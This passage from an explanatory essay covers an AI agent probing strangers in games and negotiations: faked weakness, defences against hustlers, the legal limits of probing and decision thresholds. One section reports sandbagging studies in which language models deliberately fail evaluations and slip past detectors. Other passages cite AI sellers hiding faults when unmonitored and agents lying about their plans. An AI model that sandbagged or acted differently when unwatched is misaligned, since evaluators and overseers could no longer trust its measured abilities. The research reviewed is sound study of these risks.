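This falls to zero when $q$ is about 43 percent. An error then leaves the probability of a weak player at 58 percent, the break-even point, so the agent has paid 50 cents for an answer that can't improve its decision. Strong players already miss 20 percent of problems honestly, so to reach 43 percent they only have to deliberately miss two in seven of the problems they could solve.

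A longer test recovers some of the value. Two errors in a row would still raise the probability that a player is weak to 66 percent, because strong players miss 43 percent of the problems and weak players miss 60 percent. But if strong players also miss 60 percent, their answers look the same as those of weak players, and adding more problems won't help distinguish them.

### When a probe still separates the types

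Suppose a strong player wins the 14 dollars that the agent loses, and that missing a problem on purpose costs it $c$ dollars. If the agent engages with probability $e$ after an error and never after a correct answer, faking pays whenever

$$14e > c$$

If faking an error is free, a strong player gains from it no matter how rarely the agent engages, so the agent can't safely act on an error at all. If faking costs more than the 14 dollars the engagement would bring, a strong player has no reason to fake, even if the agent always engages after an error. Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because the two types no longer behave alike.

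When the cost of faking is intermediate, the agent can deter it by engaging less often or for lower stakes. If faking costs 7 dollars, an agent that engages after slightly fewer than half of all errors makes faking unprofitable, and the problem is worth almost 0.80 dollars. Engaging after every error for slightly less than half the stakes has the same effect. Either limit works only if the counterpart believes the agent will keep to it, and once an honest error has occurred, the agent would earn more by ignoring the limit and playing for full stakes.

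### Getting taught and exploited

A familiar example is the card-room hustler, who loses small pots all evening and starts playing properly when someone suggests higher stakes. Tuomas Sandholm named this the "get taught and exploited" problem. The opponent teaches the agent a false model through its early play, then profits from the agent's response. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) raises the same possibility for agents that build a model from an opponent's first hands.

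The opponent at rock-paper-scissors can fake a weakness for free. The agent throws at random during the ten one-cent rounds, so the opponent breaks even on average whatever it throws, including the six papers that make it look paper-heavy. When the stakes rise to a dollar a round, the agent switches to scissors and the opponent throws only rock. After seven rocks, a random player is again the likelier explanation under Bayes' rule. But the agent keeps throwing scissors, since that does as well as any other throw against a random player and better against a paper-heavy one. It could lose all hundred rounds because its list of explanations doesn't include an opponent setting a trap.

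Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, trace the problem to the assumption that the opponent's strategy is fixed. In one of their games, a player chooses Up or Down, and Down always earns the player one point more than Up against the same reply. If the player keeps choosing Down, an opponent that learns will settle on a reply that leaves the player with 2 points a round. If the player chooses Up for a while, it earns only 1 point a round at first, but the opponent learns a different reply that raises this to 3. The opponent also gains in this game, but in a zero-sum game any gain for the player would be a loss for the opponent.

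People teach learning programs in this way without prompting. *Rage against the machines*, by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, describes an internet experiment in which people played against computers that followed one of five learning rules. The players did not know which rule they faced. Many tried to steer the computer's learning to their own advantage, and they could exploit every rule except imitation.

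### Weak counterparts that feign strength

A weak counterpart may want the agent to withdraw. Suppose a weak player can't refuse a game but wants to avoid losing 10 dollars to the agent. If weak players cut their error rate from 60 to 28 percent, for instance by looking up some of the answers, the practice problem again becomes worthless, and the agent turns away opponents it would have beaten. The agent could respond by sometimes engaging after a correct answer, but when nobody is faking skill, it loses an average of 6 dollars in each of those games.

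Feigning strength is harder than feigning weakness if the probe tests the skill itself. Anyone who can solve a problem can deliberately get it wrong, but someone who can't solve it needs help to get it right. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of ability than an error is of inability. An AI counterpart can still fake strength by sending the test questions to a stronger model and then playing the game with a cheaper one. If it uses the stronger model for the game too, it is a strong counterpart.

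A confident manner is much easier to fake. LivingArena's prompt told models to sound certain even when guessing. Any bargainer, however weak, could send the kind of pressure messages that TERMS-Bench includes, so an agent that withdraws because of them may be yielding to a weak counterpart.

### Language models that fail on purpose

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers mostly study it because a model might hide a dangerous ability from safety evaluators. Their experiments also show how well a language model could pass for a weak player.

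Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave three models test questions and a document about what would happen after the test. The control document gave them a reason to do well, while the others implied that they would lose some of their abilities if they scored high. A simple version of this warning had almost no effect. Another model then rewrote the warning repeatedly to make it more persuasive. The table shows percent accuracy with the control document and with the rewritten warning, mostly on 600 questions.

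| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 → 27 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 8 |
| School maths problems | 95 → 18 | 93 → 40 | 96 → 23 |
| Science and maths knowledge | 80 → 57 | 82 → 68 | 74 → 33 |
| Writing code | 87 → 87 | 83 → 55 | 87 → 0 |

Faking was easiest in arithmetic, where a model that knows the answer only has to pick another option. GPT-4o-mini planned to fail and then gave the correct answer anyway on 78 percent of the knowledge questions it had answered correctly in the control condition.

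Chaudhary also took 2,419 deliberately wrong answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama and replaced the model's written reasoning with its reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3 percent of cases, the original reasoning showed signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the correct answer. This shows that the models could do the tasks, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, since a model that was merely obeying the document would probably give the same result. For an agent testing a stranger, the motive hardly matters, because the stranger's owner can tell it to fail. The agent also normally sees only the answers, not the reasoning that reveals the sandbagging.

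Failing at a believable rate is harder. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to score a set fraction of their normal result on multiple-choice reasoning questions. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a weaker model's answers, with an adjustable setting for how strongly the training affects its answers. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

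| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen with the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | 72.2 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 35.6 |

The two larger models' scores barely changed until the requested score reached 40 percent, and then the models failed far too often. At the lowest requested scores, both scored 1.2 percent, although guessing would have scored about 25 percent. Neither model came close to 40 percent when asked for it, which is the score of the weak players in the practice-problem example. The trained model came much closer to its target.

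Psychologists check for faked impairments by comparing a person's score with the score expected from guessing. Someone who scores well below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them (*Below-Chance Blindness*, 2026). A guesser would miss all of 20 four-option questions only about three times in a thousand. The two larger models would fail this check, but small models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B put 58 percent of its answers on two of the options.

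The trained Qwen model showed a similar pattern. At the highest dial settings, which produced the lowest scores, up to 97 percent of its new errors fell on one letter, while no naturally weak model in the study reached 30 percent. It also missed more easy questions and fewer hard ones than a naturally weak model with the same score. But human coders found the same mix of mistakes in both, so an agent that reads a few wrong answers would probably not notice the difference. Gan and colleagues add that an adversary who knows about the letter count can cancel the pattern.

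*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set up a contest between a team that built underperforming models and a team that tried to detect them. Each sandbagging model had to do at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password, which proved that it still had the ability. The builders also supplied honest models to test for false alarms. Gan and colleagues write that models can use imitation to evade detectors that judge only their answers.

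### Defences and their weak points

Raising the stakes gradually makes a hustler lose more money before reaching a full-stakes game. Suppose the counterpart will play repeatedly, and a strong player posing as a weak one loses 10 dollars a game on average at full stakes. If the agent plays one game at a tenth of the stakes and then a full game, the hustler gives up 1 dollar and then wins 14. The agent can instead keep each possible loss within what the counterpart has already given away, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker method does with gifts. Each stake can then be at most five sevenths of the total staked so far. Starting from a tenth, the agent reaches full stakes in the seventh game.

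This is slow. Against a player who really is weak, the agent earns about 15 dollars from the first six games instead of 60. The agent can also lose 1.40 dollars on average in the first game, and nothing covers that loss. Luck can hide when the impostor starts to play properly, so the agent may lose several games before it leaves.

Penalizing failure on a probe directly reduces a counterpart's incentive to fail on purpose. The agent could require a deposit of more than 14 dollars, which the counterpart would forfeit after an error. However, an honest weak player would lose the deposit 60 percent of the time, so the requirement would drive away the counterparts the agent most wants to meet. The agent could also set a task in which a believable failure takes effort. Chaudhary's coding results give this idea mixed support, since Claude's score held while Llama's dropped to zero. In Gan and colleagues'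 tests, the trained model's mistakes in structured requests to software tools closely resembled those of a weaker model.

Records from other encounters show how the counterpart behaved when it had no reason to deceive this agent. Such records can be stable; Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between a LivingArena model's failures by field in the first half of the games and in the second. But those models had no reason to fail on purpose, whereas a hustler's record may consist of deliberate losses, and a new account has no record. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes manufacturing false evidence from hiding true evidence, and points out that hiding can work even where fabrication is impossible. A counterpart that chooses which past results to show can therefore look weaker or stronger than it is.

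The agent can also limit its worst-case loss whatever its model of the counterpart predicts. Li and Huang tested their audited poker strategies against an opponent that first strayed far from equilibrium play across many decisions, then switched to the best possible counter-strategy once the agent began to exploit it. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the loss limit. Without it, the agent lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand, and more than 3 chips on some hands. The limit applies to each hand, so a limit of 0.15 chips still allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over an 800-hand match. In an open-ended negotiation, where no such audit is possible, the agent can cap the amount it commits, though a cap also limits its profit from a counterpart that really is weak.

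Powers and Shoham's algorithm instead monitors its own results. It plays what looks like the best response, and if its average payoff drops below the level it could guarantee against any opponent, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that level. In their tests across many games, it had the best overall record but did less well in purely adversarial games such as rock-paper-scissors. The algorithm assumes that the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, so it doesn't account for a hustler who is waiting for the stakes to rise.

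Finally, the agent can give old evidence less weight over time. Suppose it has seen the stranger solve 20 practice problems in a row. If it gives every answer full weight, 13 straight errors bring the odds that the stranger is strong rather than weak back to even. If it discounts its accumulated evidence by 10 percent with each new problem, five errors are enough. The discounting agent notices sooner when a counterpart's play changes, but a strong player also needs fewer deliberate errors to pass for a weak one.

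## Probes taken for deception or attack

A buyer who offers $55 for a bike and backs out when the seller accepts has learned that the seller would sell at that price, but only by lying. Other probes are honest but still look bad to the seller. An agent that plans to test strangers therefore needs to know which probes are deceptive, which are illegal, and how the other side is likely to react.

### What counts as deception

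Deception means intentionally causing a false belief in someone else for one's own advantage. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition that a program can check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply it to two small games. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second one's decision.
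2. The second agent believes the statement, and the statement is false.
3. The first agent doesn't believe it.

The definition infers belief and intention from behaviour, so it applies to programs as well as people. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the statement was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting as it does, so it would be content to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

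In the first game, a player is strong with 90 percent probability and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees what the player does and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak player that retreats is attacked and scores 1. If it defends, the opponent takes it for a strong player and doesn't attack, so it scores 2. The weak player therefore defends, and all three conditions hold. It defends only to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if the opponent were never going to attack.

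A poker bluff works the same way, but few people object to it because the players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, whereas a stranger selling a bike has agreed to much less. The definition identifies deception but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

### Which probes deceive

| Probe | Example | False belief it relies on | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced test | Ten practice rounds at a cent each | None | No |
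| Real offer made partly to learn | $55 for the bike, which the agent will pay | None | No |
| Offer the agent would not honour | $55 for the bike, which the agent won't pay | That the agent will pay $55 | Yes |
| Pretended weakness | Losing the practice rounds on purpose | That the agent plays badly | Yes |

The real offer may look as suspicious to the seller as the false one, because the words are the same and only the agent's intention differs. The seller may also think $55 is the most the agent would pay. Sellers usually expect an opening bid to be below the buyer's limit, so an agent that only bids $55 is not claiming anything about its limit. The offer becomes deceptive if the agent falsely adds that $55 is all it has.

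A useful check is whether the probe would still work if the counterpart knew its purpose and knew whether the agent would follow through. The $55 offer passes if the agent will pay. A question can fail even though it commits the agent to nothing. For example, an agent that wants one bike might ask for a price on five to see how low the seller will go. That question relies on the seller's false belief that a bulk order is possible.

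### Spoofing, sham bargaining and unauthorised access

In 2010, Congress prohibited *spoofing* in US futures markets. Spoofing means placing a bid or offer with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade on it. The futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), explained in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* that the trader must intend to cancel, so recklessness isn't enough, but that a single order can violate the ban. It refused requests to also require intent to manipulate the market.

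A trader who wants to know whether a large buyer is active might place an order for one contract, be willing to have it filled, and cancel after seeing how the market moves. This looks like a good-faith cancellation, which the guidance allows. If the trader orders 500 contracts and means to cancel all of them, that seems to be spoofing, even if the only aim was to learn. A partial fill doesn't automatically excuse the order. To tell spoofing from good-faith cancellation, the CFTC looks at the market context and the trader's pattern of activity, including how often the orders get filled. The ban on spoofing doesn't cover authorised communications before a trade, so a trader who only wants information may be able to ask for it.

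The first case under the new law, in July 2013, was against Panther Energy Trading. The firm used a program to place a small order it wanted to fill on one side of the market and larger orders it planned to cancel on the other. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, predicted more cases because the regulator now had much less to prove.

The law on ordinary bargaining is looser, but a secret plan to back out may not protect the agent. In 1954, Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm for $50,000 against an owner who said he had been joking when he signed the offer. The court judged the offer by how it would have looked to a reasonable person. An agent that offers $55 for a bike only to test the seller could therefore be bound to buy it if the seller accepts.

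Some negotiators also have a duty to bargain in good faith. In the United States, employers and unions must bargain with the intention of reaching an agreement, though neither side has to concede anything. The Supreme Court held in 1956 that an employer who claims it can't afford a raise but refuses to provide evidence may be violating this duty. For commercial deals, English law recognises no general duty to negotiate in good faith. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of international contract rules, a party that starts or continues negotiations with no intention of reaching a deal is acting in bad faith and is liable for the other's losses. An agent that negotiates with ten suppliers just to learn their prices could therefore be liable under some rules and not others.

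Testing a computer system carries the most serious risk, because unauthorised access can be a crime. An agent judging a supplier's competence from its servers might scan them to list which services are running. In 2000 a federal court in Georgia found that a scan that did no damage didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking. Trying a known exploit to see whether it works is much riskier, since success means getting in without permission.

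In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. An agent sizing up a business partner has another purpose, so it may not qualify. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department also won't prosecute most cases that rest only on exceeding the access a contract allows. But the policy is not a defence in court and doesn't prevent civil suits, as Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) notes. The safe course is to get the owner's written permission, with a list of what the agent may test.

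### How people and AI agents react

A legal and honest probe can still lose the agent some goodwill, because people may distrust a partner who weighs the costs before cooperating. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on this. In one, people could look up the exact cost of cooperating before deciding. The other measured how long people spent considering the cost. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided, and those who did so were more trusted and more trustworthy.

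Later evidence is weaker. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues tried to replicate one finding from *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* with 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt and records this one as a failure.

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with about 2,600 people. One player could pay to help someone whom another player had cheated, and could check the cost first. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to that player. Players checked the cost 78 percent of the time when the observer couldn't see whether they had, and 69 percent of the time when the observer could. Observers entrusted 63 percent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 61 percent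 to those who had, a gap that could be due to chance. Among observers who understood the instructions well, the gap was about 6 points, just large enough to be statistically significant.

Refusing to help reduced trust far more than checking did. Observers entrusted only about 30 percent of their money to players who didn't help, whether or not they had checked. Helpers who skipped the check returned 49 percent of the money entrusted to them, and those who checked returned 44 percent. If these results carry over to probing, a buyer who checks carefully and then deals fairly should lose little trust. But the players were checking what helping would cost them, and a person may resent a test of their honesty or skill much more.

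A friendly gesture also earns less trust if it could be part of a plan. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people choose between a generous and a mean split of some money before a trust game. Only some of them knew that their choice might affect the later game. Verifiable generosity from people who didn't know was more persuasive than generosity that might have been strategic or a lie. An agent that opens with a small, generous trade to see how a stranger responds may therefore gain little trust.

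*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), an early experiment with negotiating programs, shows how tough bargaining can lose deals. Each program divided books, hats and balls with a person, and each side privately valued the items differently. Some programs learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could give them up later, although nobody had taught them to do this. In one exchange, a program that valued only the hats began by asking for everything except the ball, then settled for the two hats. It scored the maximum of 10, and the person scored 6.

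The table compares a program that only imitated human negotiators with the hardest bargainer, which was trained to win points and planned ahead. People thought they were negotiating with other people.

| Program | Deals reached with people (%) | Average score when there was a deal | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated people | 76.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Trained to win points | 57.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

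The hard bargainer gained nothing overall, because people often chose to score zero rather than give in. It lost deals mainly because it was stubborn, for example rephrasing the same demand every turn, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they notice feigned interest.

An agent caught deceiving its counterparts can make them more suspicious of the next agent, including an honest one. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some people used an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics as it used them. They rated their trust in the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for people without the warnings. After the researchers revealed the AI's real goal, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had at the start.

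The most trusting counterparts may lose the most trust. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used an AI model to play a customer whom another model might deceive. Lies that the other model told without being instructed to succeeded about 58 percent of the time when the customer started with high trust, and about 18 percent when it started with low trust. The high-trust customer's trust also fell further by the end. Real customers may react differently.

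AI negotiators can be good at spotting a bad partner but poor at acting on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran repeated negotiations in which one participant secretly tried to prevent agreement. Agents that kept explicit trust ratings identified the saboteur within a few games, but accurate ratings didn't consistently lead to better agreements.

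A counterpart's suspicion of a probe is often reasonable. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), AI sellers hid a transmission fault they knew about, and they got consistently higher prices when no deception detector was monitoring them. A counterpart that has met such sellers has good reason to look for a trick in an unusual offer.

### How a test can start a conflict

Suppose the owner of a server thinks one stranger in ten is an attacker, and blocks anyone who seems more than 25 percent likely to be one. Attackers scan the server 90 percent of the time, and honest strangers do so 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a scan raises the probability that a stranger is an attacker from 10 to 33 percent, so the owner blocks someone they would have dealt with before the scan.

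The agent that made the scan must now interpret the block. Suppose it thinks that one owner in ten is hostile, and that hostile owners block 90 percent of strangers while friendly owners block only 5 percent. If the agent forgets its own scan, it puts the probability that this owner is hostile at 67 percent. In fact, friendly owners block everyone who scans them, so the block is almost no evidence either way, and the probability should be about 9 percent. An agent that makes this mistake might warn others about the owner or scan again from another address, and either would confirm the owner's suspicion.

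Political scientists call a similar problem the *security dilemma*, in which a step that one side takes for its own safety looks like a threat to the other. Mahadew and Shock found that two copies of the same program can get into this kind of conflict. Retaliation led their agents to stop cooperating, although both could tell mistakes from hostility.

Between states, the same mistake can be deadly. In April 1983, US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils during an exercise. That September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders had assumed it was a US reconnaissance plane, and one had been flying in the area that night. The April flights gave them a reason to see a stray aircraft as another probe, though it's hard to say how much those flights contributed.

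### Rules for honest probing

The first rule is to honour every offer. An agent that follows it makes only offers it can afford to have accepted, and counts the possible loss as part of the probe's cost. If the agent could resell the bike for only $50, and the seller has a 30 percent chance of accepting $55, the probe costs $1.50 on average.

The agent should also say when it is testing. In the server example, suppose that honest strangers now announce their scans, and that only 5 percent of attackers scan and announce it. An announced scan would then lower the probability that the stranger is an attacker from 10 to about 3 percent, and the owner would be happy to deal.

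Attackers can copy an announcement, and if they announced every scan, the probability would go back up to 33 percent. AI agents don't always do what they announce. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated plans for the next turn with what they did in a game where they could attack each other. The statements were false 44 percent of the time when the agents had no permission to lie and 65 percent of the time when they had it. Some agents signalled peace and then attacked. The announcement therefore needs something that is hard to fake, such as a message from a verified company address or a deposit that the owner keeps if the scan does damage.

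The agent should identify itself as an AI and name its *principal*, the person or company it acts for. This can lower its earnings. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, where any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI". In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human.

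Most of the gap came from AI-labelled players getting worse terms, and only 29 percent came from other players leaving them out of deals. When human-labelled players faced one human-labelled and one AI-labelled opponent, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Describing the AI as acting for a person didn't clearly narrow the gap, which was £0.148 a round with that description and £0.160 without it. The gap also didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds.

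So an agent has a financial reason to hide what it is. Godazgar and colleagues tested only the label, though, so a good AI negotiator may recover some of the loss through skill. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes AI delegates that traded for people without the other side's knowledge, and warns that the cooperation they received might disappear if this were disclosed. An agent that conceals its nature to get a better price is deceiving its counterpart by the definition above. California also bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale.

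Probes should be few and easy to undo. In the server example, a second unannounced scan would raise the probability that the scanner is an attacker from 33 to 69 percent. A small refundable order can be canceled with little harm if the counterpart objects, whereas an exploit may crash a server.

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to train an agent to be honest. The first removed the player's incentive to influence the other agent's decision. It produced honest play in the game of strong and weak players, but failed in a second game where the player could earn points only by telling the other agent which number to bet on. The method has the same problem with probing, because a probe works by drawing a response. The second method, *shielding*, started from a policy known to be honest and replaced it only with a better-scoring policy that passed the deception check in every possible situation.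 It found the best honest policy in both games. However, these games last a single move, and checking every situation would be much harder in a real negotiation.

### Does disclosure spoil the test?

Some tests stop working once the agent discloses them. Suppose the agent overpays the seller by $5, pretending it was an accident, to see whether the seller returns the money. If the agent announces the test, almost any seller will return it, and the agent learns nothing. This probe relies on the seller falsely believing that the overpayment was a mistake. A poker player who counts how often an opponent folds deceives nobody, but announcing the count would probably change the opponent's play. An agent can keep such observations to itself without breaking any of the rules.

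Other tests work just as well when the other party knows about them. If a repair shop wants the agent's business, telling it that a question is a test gives it a reason to answer as well as it can, and the agent wants to measure that ability. A binding offer of $55 is still informative, because the seller gives up a real $55 by refusing it. The seller may hold out longer if it knows more offers are coming, so the agent should give a refusal somewhat less weight.

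Disclosing a test does the most harm when the other player gains by failing it. A strong player who could win 14 dollars from an agent that underestimates it has a reason to fail an announced practice problem on purpose. The agent can avoid this by announcing that it will test the player without saying when. Suppose it hides one test among five paid tasks, and the player loses 4 dollars for each task it fails. If the player knew which task was the test, it could fail that one and come out 10 dollars ahead. Since it doesn't know, each deliberate failure has a one-in-five chance of winning it 14 dollars. That is worth 2.80 on average, less than the 4 dollars it loses by failing.

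A test may also still work after a general warning, since the warned testers in the Tularosa study still set off decoy alerts. But a warning can change how people behave, so the agent should compare a warned counterpart only with others who received the same warning.

When only a secret test would work, the agent can often arrange the deal so that it doesn't need the result. An escrow service that holds the money until the bike arrives protects the buyer without any test of the seller's honesty.

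## Deciding whether to withdraw

Once the agent has finished probing, it has to turn its estimate of the counterpart into a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the counterpart is weak, $G$ the average gain from engaging with a weak one, $L$ the average loss to a strong one, and $W$ the outside option. Engaging is worthwhile if it pays more on average than withdrawing:

$$pG-(1-p)L > W \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L+W}{G+L}$$

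In the practice-problem example, where $G$ is 10, $L$ is 14 and $W$ is zero, the break-even point is 14/24, or about 58 percent. If the agent could earn a sure 2 dollars elsewhere, $W$ would be 2 and the break-even point would rise to 67 percent. If leaving meant forfeiting a 4-dollar deposit, $W$ would be −4 and the break-even point would fall to 42 percent. Money already spent on probes isn't in the formula because the agent can't recover it either way.

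### The cost of each mistake

Engaging with a strong player costs the agent 14 dollars compared with leaving, and refusing a weak one costs it the 10 dollars it would have won. The agent should therefore engage only when the probability that the player is weak exceeds 14/24, or about 58%. It sees every loss to a strong player but never finds out which of the players it refused were weak. If it learns only from its results, it will notice when it is too bold but not when it is too cautious, unless it occasionally accepts a doubtful player at low stakes.

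Small language models often misapply the threshold even when they have all the numbers. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases such as whether a student would drop out, and gave them the penalty for each kind of mistake. When asked directly for a probability and a decision, the models contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to half of cases. Mentioning the penalties also changed the probabilities they gave, although the evidence was the same. Three of the models contradicted themselves only 5 to 8 percent of the time when told to reason step by step. A simple safeguard is to have the model supply the probability and an ordinary program compare it with the threshold.

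Larger models seem to apply the threshold properly but overestimate their chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. A model could complete about half of the contracts, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect judge would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions roughly matched their own estimates of success, but all the models were overconfident. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

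In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time but predicted a 77 percent success rate. A counterpart's weakness is relative to the agent's own ability, so an agent that overrates itself also underrates its counterparts. If it believes a counterpart is 65 percent likely to be weak when the true figure is 45 percent, it expects to win $1.60 by engaging but loses $3.20 on average.

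### Options between playing and leaving

Lowering the stakes doesn't change the threshold. At half stakes, the agent wins 5 dollars or loses 7, so it still needs a win probability above 58 percent. A smaller game is useful because it limits the damage from a bad estimate and may teach the agent enough to decide about a larger one.

Changing how the agent plays can move the threshold. Suppose it has a near-equilibrium strategy that earns less from weak players but loses little to strong ones. People with the stronger model did better in Project Deal, so suppose the agent can also pay 2 dollars to have a more capable model play for it. The table compares these options using invented payoffs in dollars.

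| Option | Against a weak player | Against a strong player | Average at 50% | Profitable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | +10 | −14 | −2 | 58% |
| Half stakes | +5 | −7 | −1 | 58% |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +4 | −2 | +1 | 33% |
| More capable representative | +8 | −6 | +1 | 43% |

With all of these options available, the agent should leave if the probability of a weak player is below 33 percent, use the near-equilibrium strategy between 33 and 50 percent, send the representative between 50 and 80 percent, and commit fully on its own only above 80 percent. An agent that considers only full commitment and leaving would turn down profitable games when the probability is between 33 and 58 percent.

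### Choosing a poker table

A poker player can be better than the others at the table and still lose money, because the house takes a fee, the *rake*, which is usually a small percentage of each pot. Players therefore often choose a table as carefully as they choose how to play. Suppose the rake costs the agent 6 big blinds per 100 hands. If it wins 4 big blinds per 100 hands from the other players before the fee, it loses 2 overall. If it wins 12 from weaker players at another table, it keeps 6.

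A fixed fee raises the threshold, especially at low stakes. With a fee of 50 cents a game, the threshold in the example rises from 58 to 60 percent at full stakes, but to 79 percent at a tenth of the stakes, where the agent can win only a dollar. The agent also pays fees while it tests its edge by playing, but it can watch a table for free before sitting down. At the same rake, the roughly 25,000 hands needed to detect an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with AIVAT would cost 1,500 big blinds.

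Other strong players look for weak opponents too, so someone who sits down opposite the agent may have chosen it because they think it is weak.

### Who accepts the game

Suppose the agent offers a game to 100 strangers, half weak and half strong. The strong ones all accept, but only 40 percent of the weak ones do. That leaves 50 strong players and 20 weak ones, so a willing player has a 29 percent chance of being weak instead of 50 percent. The agent therefore loses 7.10 dollars on average by playing someone who accepts, instead of 2 dollars by playing a random stranger.

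The fact that a player accepts the offer can outweigh the result of a probe. If a willing player gets one practice problem wrong, the probability that the player is weak rises only to 55 percent, still below the threshold for engaging. To engage without a probe, the agent would need to believe before making the offer that at least 78 percent of strangers were weak.

The size of this effect depends on why people accept. If weak players enjoy the game and 90 percent of them accept, the probability that an accepting counterpart is weak falls only to 47 percent. If the counterpart has no choice about playing, its participation is no evidence of its skill. But the agent should be more careful with a stranger who proposes the game, particularly if the stranger has turned down other opponents.

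Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this kind of selection can shut down a market. Suppose owners value their used cars at anywhere from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners who value their cars at more than that leave too, and the average remaining car is worth about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car for sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

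An agent that asks for better terms to cover its losses to strong players may run into the same problem, because weak players are likely to be the first to refuse. Akerlof describes several institutions that help:

- A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. If a counterpart agrees to return 10 of the 14 dollars the agent might lose, the threshold drops from 58 to 29 percent, and a strong player has much less reason to accept.
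- A brand gives the buyer a way to retaliate by not buying again. An agent service that many people use has more to lose from cheating one of them than an anonymous account does.
- A merchant who can judge quality and guarantee it can act as an intermediary. The merchant can earn up to the difference between what the car is worth to the owner and to the buyer.

An intermediary has to be good at telling counterparts apart. Akerlof gives the example of lending in India, where big-city banks charged 6 to 10 percent interest and village moneylenders charged 15 to 50. Despite the gap in rates, someone who borrowed from the banks and lent in the villages without the moneylender's knowledge of the villagers would tend to attract the borrowers least likely to repay, and lose money.

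### When both sides scout

The counterpart may also be deciding whether to engage. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) studies this with matching pennies. In this game, each player picks one of two options, and one player wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. Each player first prepares a choice, then gets an imperfect report of what the other has prepared. Either can call off the round and prepare again, so they play only when both are satisfied with their reports.

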